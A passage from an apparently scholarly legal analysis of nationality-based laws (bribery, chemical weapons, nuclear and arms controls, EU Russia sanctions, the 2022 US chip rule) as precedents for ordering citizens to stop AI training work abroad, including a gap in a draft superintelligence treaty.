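Under Article 4(2), a party that "has jurisdiction to prosecute its nationals for offences committed abroad" must extend that jurisdiction to foreign bribery, "according to the same principles". A state that does not normally prosecute its citizens for crimes abroad need not do so for bribery. A state that requires double criminality can keep the requirement, although the OECD's *Commentaries on the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997) relax it by requiring only that the bribe be unlawful where it took place, even under a different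 criminal statute.

The Convention also requires parties to cooperate. If several could prosecute the same bribe, they must consult about which should do so if any of them asks. Parties must give each other legal assistance, and one that refuses to extradite a suspect solely because the suspect is its national must send the case to its own prosecutors. Where a party's law allows extradition or assistance only if the act is a crime in both countries (double criminality), the Convention treats that condition as met.

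The commentaries leave some decisions to the host state. A payment is not an offence if the written law of the official's country permits or requires it, but local custom and official tolerance do not excuse it. The drafters also excluded small "facilitation" payments, such as money to speed up a permit, from the offence. These payments are generally illegal where people make them, but the drafters doubted that prosecution by other countries would be practical or effective.

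### The American and British statutes

The original FCPA covered American citizens, but prosecutors had to show that the accused had used the mail or some other channel of US interstate commerce. The *International Anti-Bribery and Fair Competition Act of 1998* also forbids any "United States person" to act corruptly outside the United States to further a bribe, and this rule requires no such link. The term covers US nationals and organisations formed under US law, so it is narrower than the "U.S. person" of export-control law, which includes permanent residents. An individual who wilfully breaks the rule faces up to five years in prison.

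The 1998 Act also extended the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction. If an American abroad is about to pay a bribe, the Attorney General can ask a US court to forbid it, even if every step would take place overseas. This is the closest thing in either body of law to an order to stop working, because it binds a named citizen before the harm occurs and disobeying it is contempt of court. But the injunction forbids only a corrupt payment, so the citizen can keep the job.

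Britain relies on nationality too. A 2001 provision headed *Bribery and corruption committed outside the UK* covered UK nationals and companies. Section 12 of the *Bribery Act 2010* replaced it with a longer list of who is covered. A person commits the main offences abroad if the conduct would be an offence in the United Kingdom and the person has a "close connection" with the country. According to the Act's official notes, this applies even when all the acts take place abroad.

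The list of close connections is exhaustive. It includes British citizens, several other kinds of British national, UK companies, Scottish partnerships and individuals ordinarily resident in the United Kingdom. The person must have the connection at the time of the act. The law therefore covers some foreigners, but only those who make their home in Britain. A similar clause in an AI law would cover a foreign resident who went abroad for a short project, but probably not one who had moved to the host state permanently.

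### Foreigners outside the listed classes

In *United States v. Hoskins*, American prosecutors tried to reach someone outside the categories of people listed in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). Lawrence Hoskins, a British citizen, worked in Paris for the French engineering group Alstom. Prosecutors accused him of helping to bribe Indonesian officials to win a power-plant contract for Alstom's American subsidiary. He was not American and had not acted on US soil, so they charged him with conspiring with people whom the FCPA did cover.

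In 2018 the federal appeals court in New York rejected that theory. It held that Congress had carefully chosen which people the Act covered, and that prosecutors could not use the general law of conspiracy or complicity to add others. The court let prosecutors try to prove that Hoskins was an agent of the American subsidiary, because the Act covers agents. A jury convicted him in 2019, but the trial judge threw out the bribery convictions. The appeals court upheld that decision in 2022 because the evidence did not show that the subsidiary controlled his work. His convictions for money laundering stood.

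*Hoskins* interprets one American statute and sets no rule of international law, but its reasoning could limit who can be prosecuted under a stop order. Suppose Congress forbids US nationals to work on large training runs abroad, and an American engineer keeps working on one with the help of a French colleague. Under that reasoning, prosecutors could not charge the colleague as an accomplice if Congress had deliberately confined the ban to Americans.

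### The enforcement pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that stopped new FCPA investigations for 180 days unless the Attorney General approved an exception. His stated reason was that aggressive enforcement harmed American competitiveness and national security. That reasoning seems to conflict with Article 5 of the Convention, which forbids considerations of national economic interest from influencing prosecutions.

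Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche issued new guidelines on 9 June 2025 that allowed enforcement to resume but required senior approval for new cases. Prosecutors were to favour cases involving criminal cartels, harm to identifiable American competitors or threats to national security, and to leave routine business practices alone.

The statute did not change, and federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could still prosecute a bribe paid during the pause. The government was never likely to enforce the nationality rule heavily, either. In 1998 the Congressional Budget Office expected it to pursue few of the additional cases that the amendment made possible. An engineer deciding whether to obey a stop order would probably consider how long the government was likely to enforce it.

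### How far the precedents support a ban on AI work

A tax takes part of what the work earns but lets the citizen continue. Cook kept his property and his home in Mexico, while an engineer who obeys a stop order loses a job. This distinction weakens at high rates, since a 100 per cent tax on wages from large training runs would drive out most engineers as surely as a ban. But the Revenue Act of 1921 set normal rates of 4 and 8 per cent, so *Cook* does not establish that a state may make lawful foreign work impossible, whether by tax or by prohibition.

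The bribery laws prohibit conduct that the host state normally prohibits too. When the United States punishes an American for bribing an Indonesian official, it supports Indonesia's own law. A ban on AI work would override the host state's choice to allow that work. If the home state copied the bribery laws' exception for payments permitted by the host state's written law, an engineer on a licensed training run would have a complete defence. An engineer in a country with no law on training runs might not, because the exception requires written permission, not just official tolerance.

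A defender of stop orders can reply that the legal basis, nationality, is the same in all three cases. The Convention's wording supports this, since Article 4(2) presupposes that some states already have jurisdiction over their nationals abroad and builds on it. The Convention also covers bribes to officials of any foreign country, including countries that never joined. Those countries have not consented, so a home state that prosecutes its citizen for bribing one of their officials must be relying on a power that exists without the treaty.

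That reply is right about jurisdiction to prescribe. If nationality is enough to justify a tax on lawful income and a prison sentence for bribery, a host state cannot defeat a stop order merely by showing that the work is legal there or that no treaty covers it. But the reply does not show that states often use the power this way. Congress removed the FCPA's link to interstate commerce only when it had a treaty to implement. Italy's surrogacy law, which implements no comparable treaty, is a closer precedent on this point.

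Without these features, the home state's law would also be harder to enforce. Under the Convention, a host government helps to collect evidence and may hand over the suspect. A government that has licensed a training run has no reason to do either. A treaty on AI could fill this gap by requiring its parties to criminalise work on runs above an agreed size, and by treating double criminality as met. But only host states that joined would have to help, and a laboratory that wanted to continue would have good reason to operate in one that had not.

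## Laws that forbid citizens to do weapons, nuclear or military work for others

A host state outside an AI treaty has no duty to help the treaty's members stop a training run in its territory. The *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) partly addresses a similar problem with foreign weapons plants by requiring each member state to make chemical weapons work a crime for its nationals anywhere in the world. In other fields, the United States, Australia and the European Union have restricted work for foreign governments and companies without a treaty requiring them to. These laws resemble a stop order more closely than tax or bribery laws do, because they control what people may do with their skills.

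### The duty in the Chemical Weapons Convention

In Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and never to help anyone else do so "in any way". This promise binds governments but does not by itself make it a crime for a chemist to work at a foreign nerve-agent plant, so Article VII requires each party to pass laws that do.

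Article VII requires each party to prohibit individuals and companies on its territory, or in any other place under its jurisdiction, from doing what the Convention forbids to states, and to attach criminal penalties. Article VII(1)(c) requires the party to extend those penalties to acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". A natural person is a human being, so the clause covers a chemist working abroad but does not oblige a state to pursue its companies there.

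Section 410 permits a state to forbid the chemist's work but does not require it to. The Convention does require such a law, so a party without one is breaching an obligation to every other party, and any of them can complain. Each party still decides whether to prosecute in a given case, since the clause requires a law but does not mention trials.

The duty also removes two exceptions that the bribery convention allows. A state that normally confines its criminal law to its own territory must extend it abroad for chemical weapons. Article VII(1)(c) also has no exception for double criminality, which would let a state require that the act be a crime where it was committed. This omission matters mainly when the plant is in one of the few countries that never joined, because all members must outlaw the same acts. The home state must then treat the work as a crime even if the host government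 owns the plant and pays the chemist's salary. Of the precedents for a stop order, this one gives the clearest treaty support for overriding a host state's decision to allow the work.

The clause ends with the words "in conformity with international law", so it gives the home state no power to arrest the chemist abroad. Members must give each other legal assistance, but a country outside the Convention has no duty to help them.

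Many governments were slow to do what they had promised. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention, lists the extension to nationals abroad as a requirement in its checklist for legislators, *National implementing legislation*. But Sims (2003) reported in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* that by February 2003, almost six years after the treaty took effect, only 82 parties (55 per cent) had told the OPCW what laws they had passed. Only 42 had laws that covered all the key areas. Of the 86 parties that answered a questionnaire, 11 had no law enforcing Article I. These figures come from the Convention's early years, but the members of an AI treaty would have to legislate sooner.

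Some legislatures copied the clause closely. According to a briefing for the Hong Kong Legislative Council, Hong Kong's bill extended the ban to acts abroad by Chinese nationals who are permanent residents of Hong Kong. The stated reason was that the Convention required it.

Under the Convention, whether a toxic chemical is a weapon depends on its purpose. The same substance is lawful in a factory that makes medicines or pesticides, and Article VI protects peaceful uses. A chemist therefore has to stop only if the work contributes to a chemical weapon, which nearly every government condemns. A limit measured in FLOP, however, would apply to AI engineers whatever the purpose of their work. It would cover one who trains a large model to design medicines as well as one who trains a model for cyberattacks.

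### How the United States put the duty into law

The US Code's *Chapter 11B—Chemical Weapons* makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or use a chemical weapon, or to assist someone else "in any way" to do so. The law applies to US nationals even when they commit the offence outside the United States. An offender can be imprisoned for any term of years, or sentenced to death if the offence kills someone.

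The government also has milder options. It can sue for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, and it has to prove only that the violation more likely than not occurred. After notice and a hearing, the President can take away an offender's right to export goods or technology from the United States, and the law expressly includes US nationals abroad. *Injunctions* (2021), another section of the US Code, lets the government ask a court for an order against the prohibited conduct or preparation for it.

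Together these provisions contain most of the elements of a stop order. Suppose an American chemist has accepted a job at a weapons plant overseas. The government could ask a court to forbid the work before the chemist has made anything. If the chemist disobeyed, the government could apply pressure through the chemist's money and business interests in the United States. Unlike an American ordered not to pay a bribe, the chemist could obey only by leaving the job.

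The phrase "in any way" would be too broad for an AI law, because it would cover the electrician who maintains a data centre's cooling system and the lawyer who negotiates its lease. Congress could accept such a broad rule for nerve gas because few people innocently help to make it. A ban on AI work would need to list the jobs it covers, much as the 2022 US rule on chipmaking in China lists specific acts.

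### Nuclear work and Part 810

Section 57b of the US Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to take part, directly or indirectly, in developing or producing special nuclear material outside the United States without authorisation. Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, so the ban covers civilian engineering as well as work on bombs.

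The Department of Energy's *Assistance To Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, usually known as Part 810, sets out who needs permission and how to get it. The rules apply to all persons "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". According to *10 CFR Part 810*, the department's commentary on the 2015 revision, these can include US citizens, foreign nationals and American companies' subsidiaries abroad, and the activity can take place in the United States or in another country. An American who designs reactor cores for a foreign company therefore needs authorisation even when the whole project is overseas.

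Assistance includes instruction, skills, training, working knowledge, consulting services and anything else the Secretary of Energy adds. Development includes every phase before production, beginning with design research and design concepts. An engineer could break the rules just by explaining from memory how to solve a design problem.

The rules do not cover publicly available information or the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish. They also do not cover uranium mining or most work on fusion reactors. An AI law with the same exception for published science would let a citizen teach published training methods at a foreign university. It could still stop the same person from using unpublished know-how at a foreign laboratory, which probably hired them for it.

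Authorisation comes in two forms. General authorisation is a standing permission that requires no application. It covers most work in the countries listed in an appendix, which include close American allies but not China. Specific authorisation requires an individual application. An engineer needs it to do listed work in any country outside the appendix, or to share sensitive technology, such as uranium enrichment, with any foreign country. Before granting it, the Secretary of Energy must get the State Department's agreement and consult three other agencies. Anyone unsure whether a job needs permission can ask the Department of Energy, which normally answers within 30 days, but only a written interpretation by its General Counsel binds the department.

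The rules are less strict for safety work. An engineer may help to prevent or correct a radiological emergency at a foreign reactor under international safeguards if nobody else can deal with it, provided the Department of Energy receives advance notice and does not object within 48 hours. The engineer needs the department's approval, on a 45-day timetable, to give other safety advice to existing civilian reactors under safeguards. Full-time employees of the International Atomic Energy Agency have general authorisation. A stop order could likewise let citizens continue testing a foreign model for dangerous abilities while forbidding them to make it more capable. The host laboratory would have to keep the two kinds of work apart, which is hard when the same team tests a model and then uses the results to improve it.

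The Secretary can also revoke, suspend or modify an authorisation in some circumstances. For an engineer already working abroad, a revocation has much the same effect as a stop order, because it becomes a crime to continue work that was previously lawful.

Wilful violators face up to ten years in prison under the Atomic Energy Act. The maximum rises to life if they intended to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. In 2018 Congress added civil penalties, which do not require a criminal trial.

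Part 810 is a fairly good answer to the objection that the host state permits the work a stop order would forbid. The host state usually permits the reactor work and often owns the company that does it, yet the United States requires its citizens to seek its permission first. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, so it is hard to argue that a host state does wrong by building a power station. However, an enrichment plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb, and governments have spent decades agreeing how to inspect such plants. They have no similar agreement about which AI training runs are dangerous.

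### The prosecution of Allen Ho

American prosecutors used section 57b against Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, a nuclear engineer born in Taiwan who had become a US citizen. Ho owned a consulting company in Delaware and worked as a senior adviser to China General Nuclear Power, a Chinese state-owned company. A federal grand jury in Tennessee indicted him, his company and the Chinese company in April 2016.

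According to the Justice Department, between 1997 and 2016 Ho recruited nuclear experts in the United States to help the Chinese company with small reactors, fuel assemblies, instruments for reactor cores and computer codes for reactor design. He arranged their contracts, pay and travel to China. Neither he nor the Chinese company had authorisation. Ho pleaded guilty to conspiracy in January 2017, and that August the judge sentenced him to two years in prison and a $20,000 fine.

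The Chinese company and its reactors were abroad, and some of the experts travelled there to help. But Ho recruited those experts and ran his consulting business in the United States, so prosecutors could rely on acts on American soil as well as on his citizenship. The case shows that the government will imprison someone for supplying expertise to a civilian project that the host state wants, but it leaves open whether a court would convict an American who had moved to China years earlier, recruited nobody at home and simply worked there.

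Such cases may be rare in any field. The Congressional Research Service (2012) found that a surprising number of federal criminal laws apply abroad, but prosecutors have brought relatively few cases under them. It suggested that practical, legal and sometimes diplomatic difficulties discourage prosecution. Unlike Ho, an engineer who stays in the host state is beyond the reach of an American court.

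### Military services and the hackers in the Emirates

The State Department runs a similar system for military work. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, an American needs a licence to provide a "defense service" to a foreigner. The term includes training foreign forces and helping to design, make, test, repair or use an item on the US Munitions List, the government's list of military goods and technology. The rule applies to citizens and permanent residents, both in the United States and abroad. An American employed by a foreign arms maker may therefore need a licence to do the job. The department's policy is to refuse licences for work that benefits China, so the requirement amounts to a ban on that work. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

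In September 2021 the Justice Department announced a settlement with Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, who had all served in the US intelligence services or armed forces. Baier and Adams were US citizens, and Gericke was a former citizen. They had left an American contractor for senior jobs at a company in the United Arab Emirates, where they supervised hacking operations for the Emirati government between 2016 and 2019. Prosecutors said that this work was a defence service requiring a licence, that the men had been warned of this several times and that they never obtained one. Some of the hacking relied on computers in the United States, and the charges included computer fraud.

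The men agreed to pay a total of $1,685,000, and the government agreed to drop the charges after three years if they kept to the terms. They lost any security clearances and accepted a lifetime ban on new American ones. They also promised not to take jobs that involved this kind of hacking or supplying defence services, and to stay away from certain Emirati organisations.

These terms come close to a personal stop order. They bar named individuals from specified work and specified employers, under threat of prosecution. But the men agreed to the terms to avoid a trial, so no court decided whether the government could have imposed them without their consent. The licensing rule also does not cover most AI work. A commercial language model is not normally on the Munitions List, and a citizen who helps train one for a foreign laboratory does not provide a defence service unless the project has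 a military side.

### Australia's permission rule

Australia adopted a similar rule after reports that China was recruiting former Western military pilots as instructors. Under the Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets) Act 2024, certain former members of the armed forces and former defence staff need permission to work for a foreign military or government body. Other citizens and permanent residents need permission to train such a body in military tactics or in the use of listed military goods and technology. The maximum penalty for breaking either rule is 20 years in prison. Work for Australia's closest allies is exempt.

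The justification for the first offence has little to do with nationality. A former fighter pilot was trained at public expense and knows state secrets, much as a former employee knows a company's trade secrets. The same justification could apply to an engineer who once worked in a government AI laboratory, but not to one who trained at a foreign university and has never had a clearance.

The second offence is a better precedent for a stop order, because it can apply to an Australian who never served in the military and knows no secrets. It is still much narrower than a ban on AI work. It covers only training given to a foreign military or government body, so it does not apply to an ordinary job with a private laboratory.

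### The European rule on Russian company boards

These American and Australian rules all let a person begin work with permission. The European Union has gone further and told some of its nationals to give up posts they already held. Its main sanctions regulation on Russia, Regulation 833/2014, applies to nationals of member states "inside or outside" the Union. In October 2022 the Council of the EU added a ban on holding any post on the governing bodies of certain listed Russian state-owned companies, which took effect on 22 October. In December it extended the ban to many more companies that the Russian state owned or controlled, with effect from 16 January 2023.

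The ban made it illegal to "hold" a post, not just to accept one, so directors already in office when it began broke the law if they stayed. A German citizen living in Moscow therefore had a few weeks to resign or get an exemption from a national authority, even though Russian law allowed the appointment. This is the closest current law comes to requiring people to resign from a foreign employer because of their nationality.

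Member states enforce EU sanctions. A 2024 EU directive requires them to criminalise intentional sanctions violations and to take jurisdiction over offences their nationals commit anywhere in the world.

A director is easier to target than an engineer. Company registers and websites list directors, so a government can check whether one has left, while an engineer's name may not be public. Many directors also have other positions and a reputation at home to protect. Directors control a company and lend it respectability, which most staff do not, and the EU did not order every European employee of those companies to leave. The EU was also responding to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a grave breach of international law. A host state that permits a large training run has broken no comparable rule, at least until a treaty creates one.

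### The gap in the draft superintelligence treaty

A draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop work towards AI able to defeat humanity. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. Article IV would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and Article VIII would ban research that makes AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

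The draft borrows repeatedly from the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, for example on inspections and disputes, but leaves out Article VII(1)(c). Each party must prevent banned training runs and banned research "by any entity within its jurisdiction". Under Article IX, each party must create an agency that penalises "domestic researchers and organizations". No provision expressly requires a party to forbid its nationals to do this work in another country. An earlier version of the draft's article on research has the same limit. It appears as *Article VIII* on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by the institute's leaders.

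"Jurisdiction" in section 410 can be read in more than one way. A willing government could read it to include nationality, which would cover an engineer working abroad. But the word can also mean territory, or the places a state controls, and a reluctant government could choose that meaning and do nothing about its citizens abroad. The drafters of the chemical weapons treaty avoided this ambiguity by writing one clause for places under a state's jurisdiction and a separate one for its nationals.

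Article VIII(4) comes closer. It bars parties from assisting or encouraging prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising or teaching it. Scher and colleagues explain that this paragraph would apply if a company in one country hired an employee in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states would then be responsible for the part that happened within its borders. But the example divides the work by place and does not cover a citizen of a fourth country who has moved to the laboratory.

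The draft treaty does not require parties to order their citizens to leave AI laboratories abroad. This gap would matter little if every country joined, because the host state would have to close the laboratory itself. But the draft expects that some countries may stay out. Article I asks parties to assist, or at least not to obstruct, reasonable measures against dangerous AI development in those countries. Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against them, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, though parties should normally try trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans first. A party could therefore end up considering an air strike on a data centre where its own citizens were lawfully working.

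One sentence modelled on the chemical weapons clause would close the gap:

> Each Party shall extend its penal legislation to any training run prohibited by Article IV, and any research prohibited by Article VIII, that a natural person possessing its nationality conducts or knowingly assists anywhere, in conformity with international law.

This sentence would require a party to legislate for its nationals in non-member countries, and the party could not use double criminality as an excuse. "Knowingly" protects people who don't know what their work is for, but the treaty would still need to say which jobs count as assistance. That matters more here than in the chemical weapons treaty because the draft treats any unauthorised AI development over its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, so an engineer could not use a harmless purpose as a defence.

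In a footnote to the draft, Scher and colleagues also suggest that parties could explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Prosecutors could then try to use universal jurisdiction, which covers engineers of every nationality, but governments are much further from agreeing on that than on rules for their own citizens.

The other idea is to pay researchers to do something else. After the Soviet Union collapsed, governments feared that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their knowledge, and in 1994 they set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep those scientists in peaceful work. The draft cites the centre as a model for researchers who lose their jobs under an AI treaty. The number of people seems manageable, since the draft estimates that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. An engineer with a good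 offer at home has less reason to defy a stop order, and the host state has little ground to object if the home state offers a better salary.

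## The 2022 US rule on citizens who help make advanced chips in China

A government that wants its citizens to leave a foreign project currently has to act without a treaty on AI. The United States did something similar in October 2022, when it required Americans everywhere to get a licence for certain work connected with making advanced chips in China. The work was ordinary commercial engineering that the Chinese government wanted done, and it is closely related to AI because large training runs depend on advanced chips. But the rule covers much less work than many people believed when it came out.

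### The older ban on supporting weapons programmes

The rule is part of section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Most of these regulations control goods, software and technology, but section 744.6 controls what a "U.S. person" does, even when no American item is transferred. The term covers US citizens, permanent residents, and certain refugees and people with asylum, according to BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023). It also covers companies organised under US law and anyone in the United States.

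The government first restricted Americans' activities in this way in 1991, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) recounts in a later proposal. The current text is in the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, part of the government's online code of regulations. Under paragraph (b), a U.S. person needs a licence to "support" any of the following:

- nuclear explosive devices, outside a list of exempt countries;
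- missiles, in certain countries of concern;
- chemical or biological weapons, anywhere in the world;
- whole plants for making the ingredients of chemical weapons, outside a group of countries that coordinate their export controls;
- military intelligence, for China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, and countries that the United States embargoes or considers sponsors of terrorism.

"Support" includes moving foreign goods to these users, helping someone else to do so, and "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may help one of the listed activities. For example, an American accountant at a foreign company needs a licence to keep the job if the accountant knows that the company's motors go into missiles in one of the countries concerned. The government does not have to show that the bookkeeping made any difference to the missiles.

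This definition lets the state regulate a job, so a person who cannot get a licence has to leave it. But it covers only jobs linked to a weapon or an intelligence service, and the person has to know about the link. Section 744.6 also does not apply where another department already requires permission, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear work under Part 810.

### Notices to one person or to everyone

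Paragraph (c)(1) lets BIS tell people that they need a licence because an activity "could involve" the listed kinds of support. Lawyers call this an is-informed notice. BIS can send it to a named person or publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or order an individual notice. It can be oral at first, but a signed written notice must follow within two working days. People who receive no notice must still obey paragraph (b).

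An individual notice comes very close to a personal stop order. If BIS phones an American engineer abroad and tells them that their work could support a missile programme, the engineer must stop or get a licence, which BIS will refuse if the work would make a "material contribution" to the missiles. Section 744.6 does not require BIS to hold a hearing or go to court first, whereas the government needs a court injunction to forbid chemical weapons work in advance.

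In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this power to notify every U.S. person at once, in a new paragraph (c)(2), that certain work on producing advanced chips in China required a licence, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explains why. Advanced chips can help simulate nuclear explosions and missile flights, but the existing controls generally applied only when Americans knew they were contributing to a weapons programme. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, so an American engineer may have no idea where a chip will end up.

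BIS acknowledged that chipmaking equipment has great commercial value in fields such as health care and transport, but it regulated civilian work because of what the product might later do. People often make the same argument for limiting large training runs. An obvious objection is that weapons designers also need steel and electricity, so the argument could justify controlling work in almost any industry.

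BIS used technical thresholds to limit the rule's scope. The rule is aimed at factories that make processors of roughly the 14-to-16-nanometre generation or newer, flash memory with at least 128 layers, or advanced working memory. A FLOP limit would set a similar boundary for AI.

### The chip work that needs a licence

Paragraph (c)(2) now applies to China, Macau and other countries under US arms restrictions, including Russia. It covers items for a factory that makes advanced chips, if the factory's owner has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in one of those places. It also covers certain advanced chipmaking tools, whatever the buyer plans to do with them.

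Paragraph (c)(2) covers items that the export regulations do not otherwise control, such as a Japanese etching tool with no American content. Other sections already cover machines that come from the United States or contain enough American parts or technology. The United States claims no jurisdiction over the Japanese tool, so it regulates the American who handles it. This makes the rule a good example of nationality jurisdiction, although it also covers permanent residents.

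An American needs a licence to deliver or service such an item, or to authorise its shipment or transfer. "Item" includes software and technical know-how as well as machines, so an engineer who sends the factory an unpublished foreign production method may be delivering an item.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its 2023 revision of the rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, that Americans need a licence only if they have the relevant knowledge. But BIS will consider what a company's officers should have known as well as what they did know. Keeping information from executives to avoid the licence requirement may itself be a violation.

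The rule also requires a licence when an American knows that specialised foreign equipment will go to a Chinese-owned chip factory but does not know whether the factory makes advanced chips. A stop order on AI work could copy this provision, since a laboratory may not tell its staff how large a training run will be. Engineers would then need permission unless they had good reason to believe that the run was below the FLOP limit. This would close an easy loophole, but it would be hard on junior staff, who have little chance of finding out the run's size.

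### The jobs that Americans can keep

For chipmaking, the rule covers only the authorising, delivering and servicing of items (paragraph (c)(2)). Its paragraph on "employment", (b), applies only where the person knows that the work may help a weapons programme or military intelligence. The common claim that the rule bars Americans from all work at Chinese chip companies confuses these two paragraphs. Just after the rule's release, Gordon (2022), in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms*, warned that it could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives and perhaps make them choose between their citizenship and their job.

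For an American dealing with a Japanese machine of the kind described above, at a Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips, paragraph (c)(2) has these results:

| The American's role | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Executive of the Chinese company who authorises the machine's shipment | Yes |
| Technician employed by the Chinese company who repairs the machine | Yes |
| Technician employed by the Japanese manufacturer who repairs the machine | No, since November 2023 |
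| Clerk who prepares the shipping documents | No |
| Lawyer who advises on the export rules | No |
| Worker who packages finished chips | No |

BIS told Americans at multinational companies that they might comply by "simply excluding themselves" from the restricted activities. An executive could keep the job and leave decisions about those activities to colleagues who are not U.S. persons. This works for someone with many duties, but a technician who spends every day repairing machines on an advanced production line would have little left to do.

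The rule also does not cover published information or the results of fundamental research, so an American can explain a published method to a Chinese chipmaker. But BIS warned that anyone who acquired controlled technology or source code in the United States may need a separate licence to share it with Chinese nationals. An American may therefore be allowed to keep a job at a Chinese chip company but not to use some of the knowledge they were hired for.

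The exclusion that covers the Japanese manufacturer's technician applies to people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or listed allied countries, unless a company from China or another restricted country owns a majority of the employer. Freelancers get the exclusion only for the work they do for such companies. An American freelancer who also repairs machines for a Chinese company needs a licence for that job.

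A stop order with a similar exclusion would let citizens work on large training runs for laboratories in allied countries but not for others. That could make sense if the home state feared a rival's military power. If it feared the AI model itself, as supporters of a ban on superintelligence do, the exclusion would be hard to defend, because an ally could train an equally dangerous model.

### October 2022

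BIS released the rule on Friday 7 October 2022, and the restrictions on U.S. persons took effect five days later, on Wednesday 12 October, after a holiday weekend. The Federal Register formally published the rule on 13 October, a day after those restrictions began. BIS gave people less time than it gave certain goods already in transit, which could proceed under the old rules until 7 November.

Companies reacted at once, and some went further than the rule required. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, asked all its US employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule, according to RANE's *The U.S. Deals China's Semiconductor Sector With Its Biggest Blow Yet* (2022). investingLive summarised a Wall Street Journal report that American equipment suppliers had withdrawn staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's leading maker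 of memory chips. Asia Times relayed a Taiwanese report that American engineers from the equipment makers KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron had begun to leave Chinese factories the weekend before the restrictions took effect.

Naura Technology, a chip equipment maker in Beijing, told its American engineers to stop research and development work immediately, according to an unnamed source in the South China Morning Post's *China's top chip equipment maker removes US employees*. BIS's later guidance may not have covered much of that work. But Naura had its own reason to be careful, because BIS can punish a foreign company by adding it to the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. In 2023 BIS warned that foreigners who direct Americans to do restricted work could be added to the list. A home state may therefore be able to get an engineer to stop work by threatening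 the employer's supplies, at least if the employer depends on them.

Reports about the rule often repeat a figure from the Wall Street Journal, which reported on 16 October 2022 that 43 Americans held senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Jeong's *What about US export controls... "At least 43 Americans hold executive positions* explains that the reporters used company disclosures and websites, and that most of the people they found were chief executives, vice presidents or similar. According to Cao's *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle*, several executives at affected companies had gained US citizenship while working in the American chip industry and then returned to China.

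The 43 were people whom the rule might affect, whether or not they resigned. The count leaves out ordinary engineers, whose names companies seldom publish. At least one executive in the industry later gave up US citizenship.

BIS had expected only five additional licence applications a year under paragraph (c)(2)(i), which covers factories known to make advanced chips. That seems far lower than the number of people who stopped work. Many Americans probably saw no point in applying, because BIS had announced that it would refuse most applications.

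On 28 October, 16 days after the restrictions took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) clarified that only authorising, delivering and servicing counted, and that clerical workers were exempt. ArentFox Schiff's *Just the Facts* remarked that one of these clarifications "would have been a nice thing to know" when the bureau released the rule. JD Supra's *Commerce Issues Guidance* said it was still unclear how much comfort the guidance would give. An official quoted in The Export Practitioner (2023) said the restriction on Americans "was not trying to go after the billing clerk", but admitted that it had surprised many people.

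The confusion probably made the rule more effective at first, because companies withdrew people before they knew whether they had to. A training run may last only months, so a home state might welcome a few weeks of excessive caution. But that caution harms people whose work was lawful all along. BIS later expressed regret that companies had stopped activities that the October rules did not restrict.

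### The 2023 revision and the licence policy

In October 2023 BIS moved much of its guidance into the regulation and extended paragraph (c)(2) to the other countries under US arms restrictions. It also added the exclusion for Americans who work for US and allied companies. Once these changes took effect on 17 November 2023, paragraph (c)(2) no longer prevented ASML's American staff from serving Chinese factories, though other export controls still could.

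One commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that no US ally had imposed a similar rule on its own citizens on chipmaking in China. BIS did not dispute this, but replied that it had changed the rule to avoid unduly limiting Americans' ability to work for companies in closely allied countries. The lack of similar rules among allies weakens the US rule as evidence of international practice. The rule shows that one powerful state claims the power to restrict its citizens' commercial work abroad, but not that other states use such a power in the same way. The lack of allied rules also creates a practical problem, because a Chinese factory can replace an American technician with a Dutch or Japanese one if the Dutch or Japanese government allows it.

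Several companies asked BIS to publish a list of the factories concerned, so they would not each have to investigate every customer. BIS replied that it generally preferred to name companies where it could, but that no list would be complete. A state restricting AI work would face the same choice. If it named laboratories, engineers would know exactly where they could not work, but a laboratory could move a training run to a new company not yet on the list.

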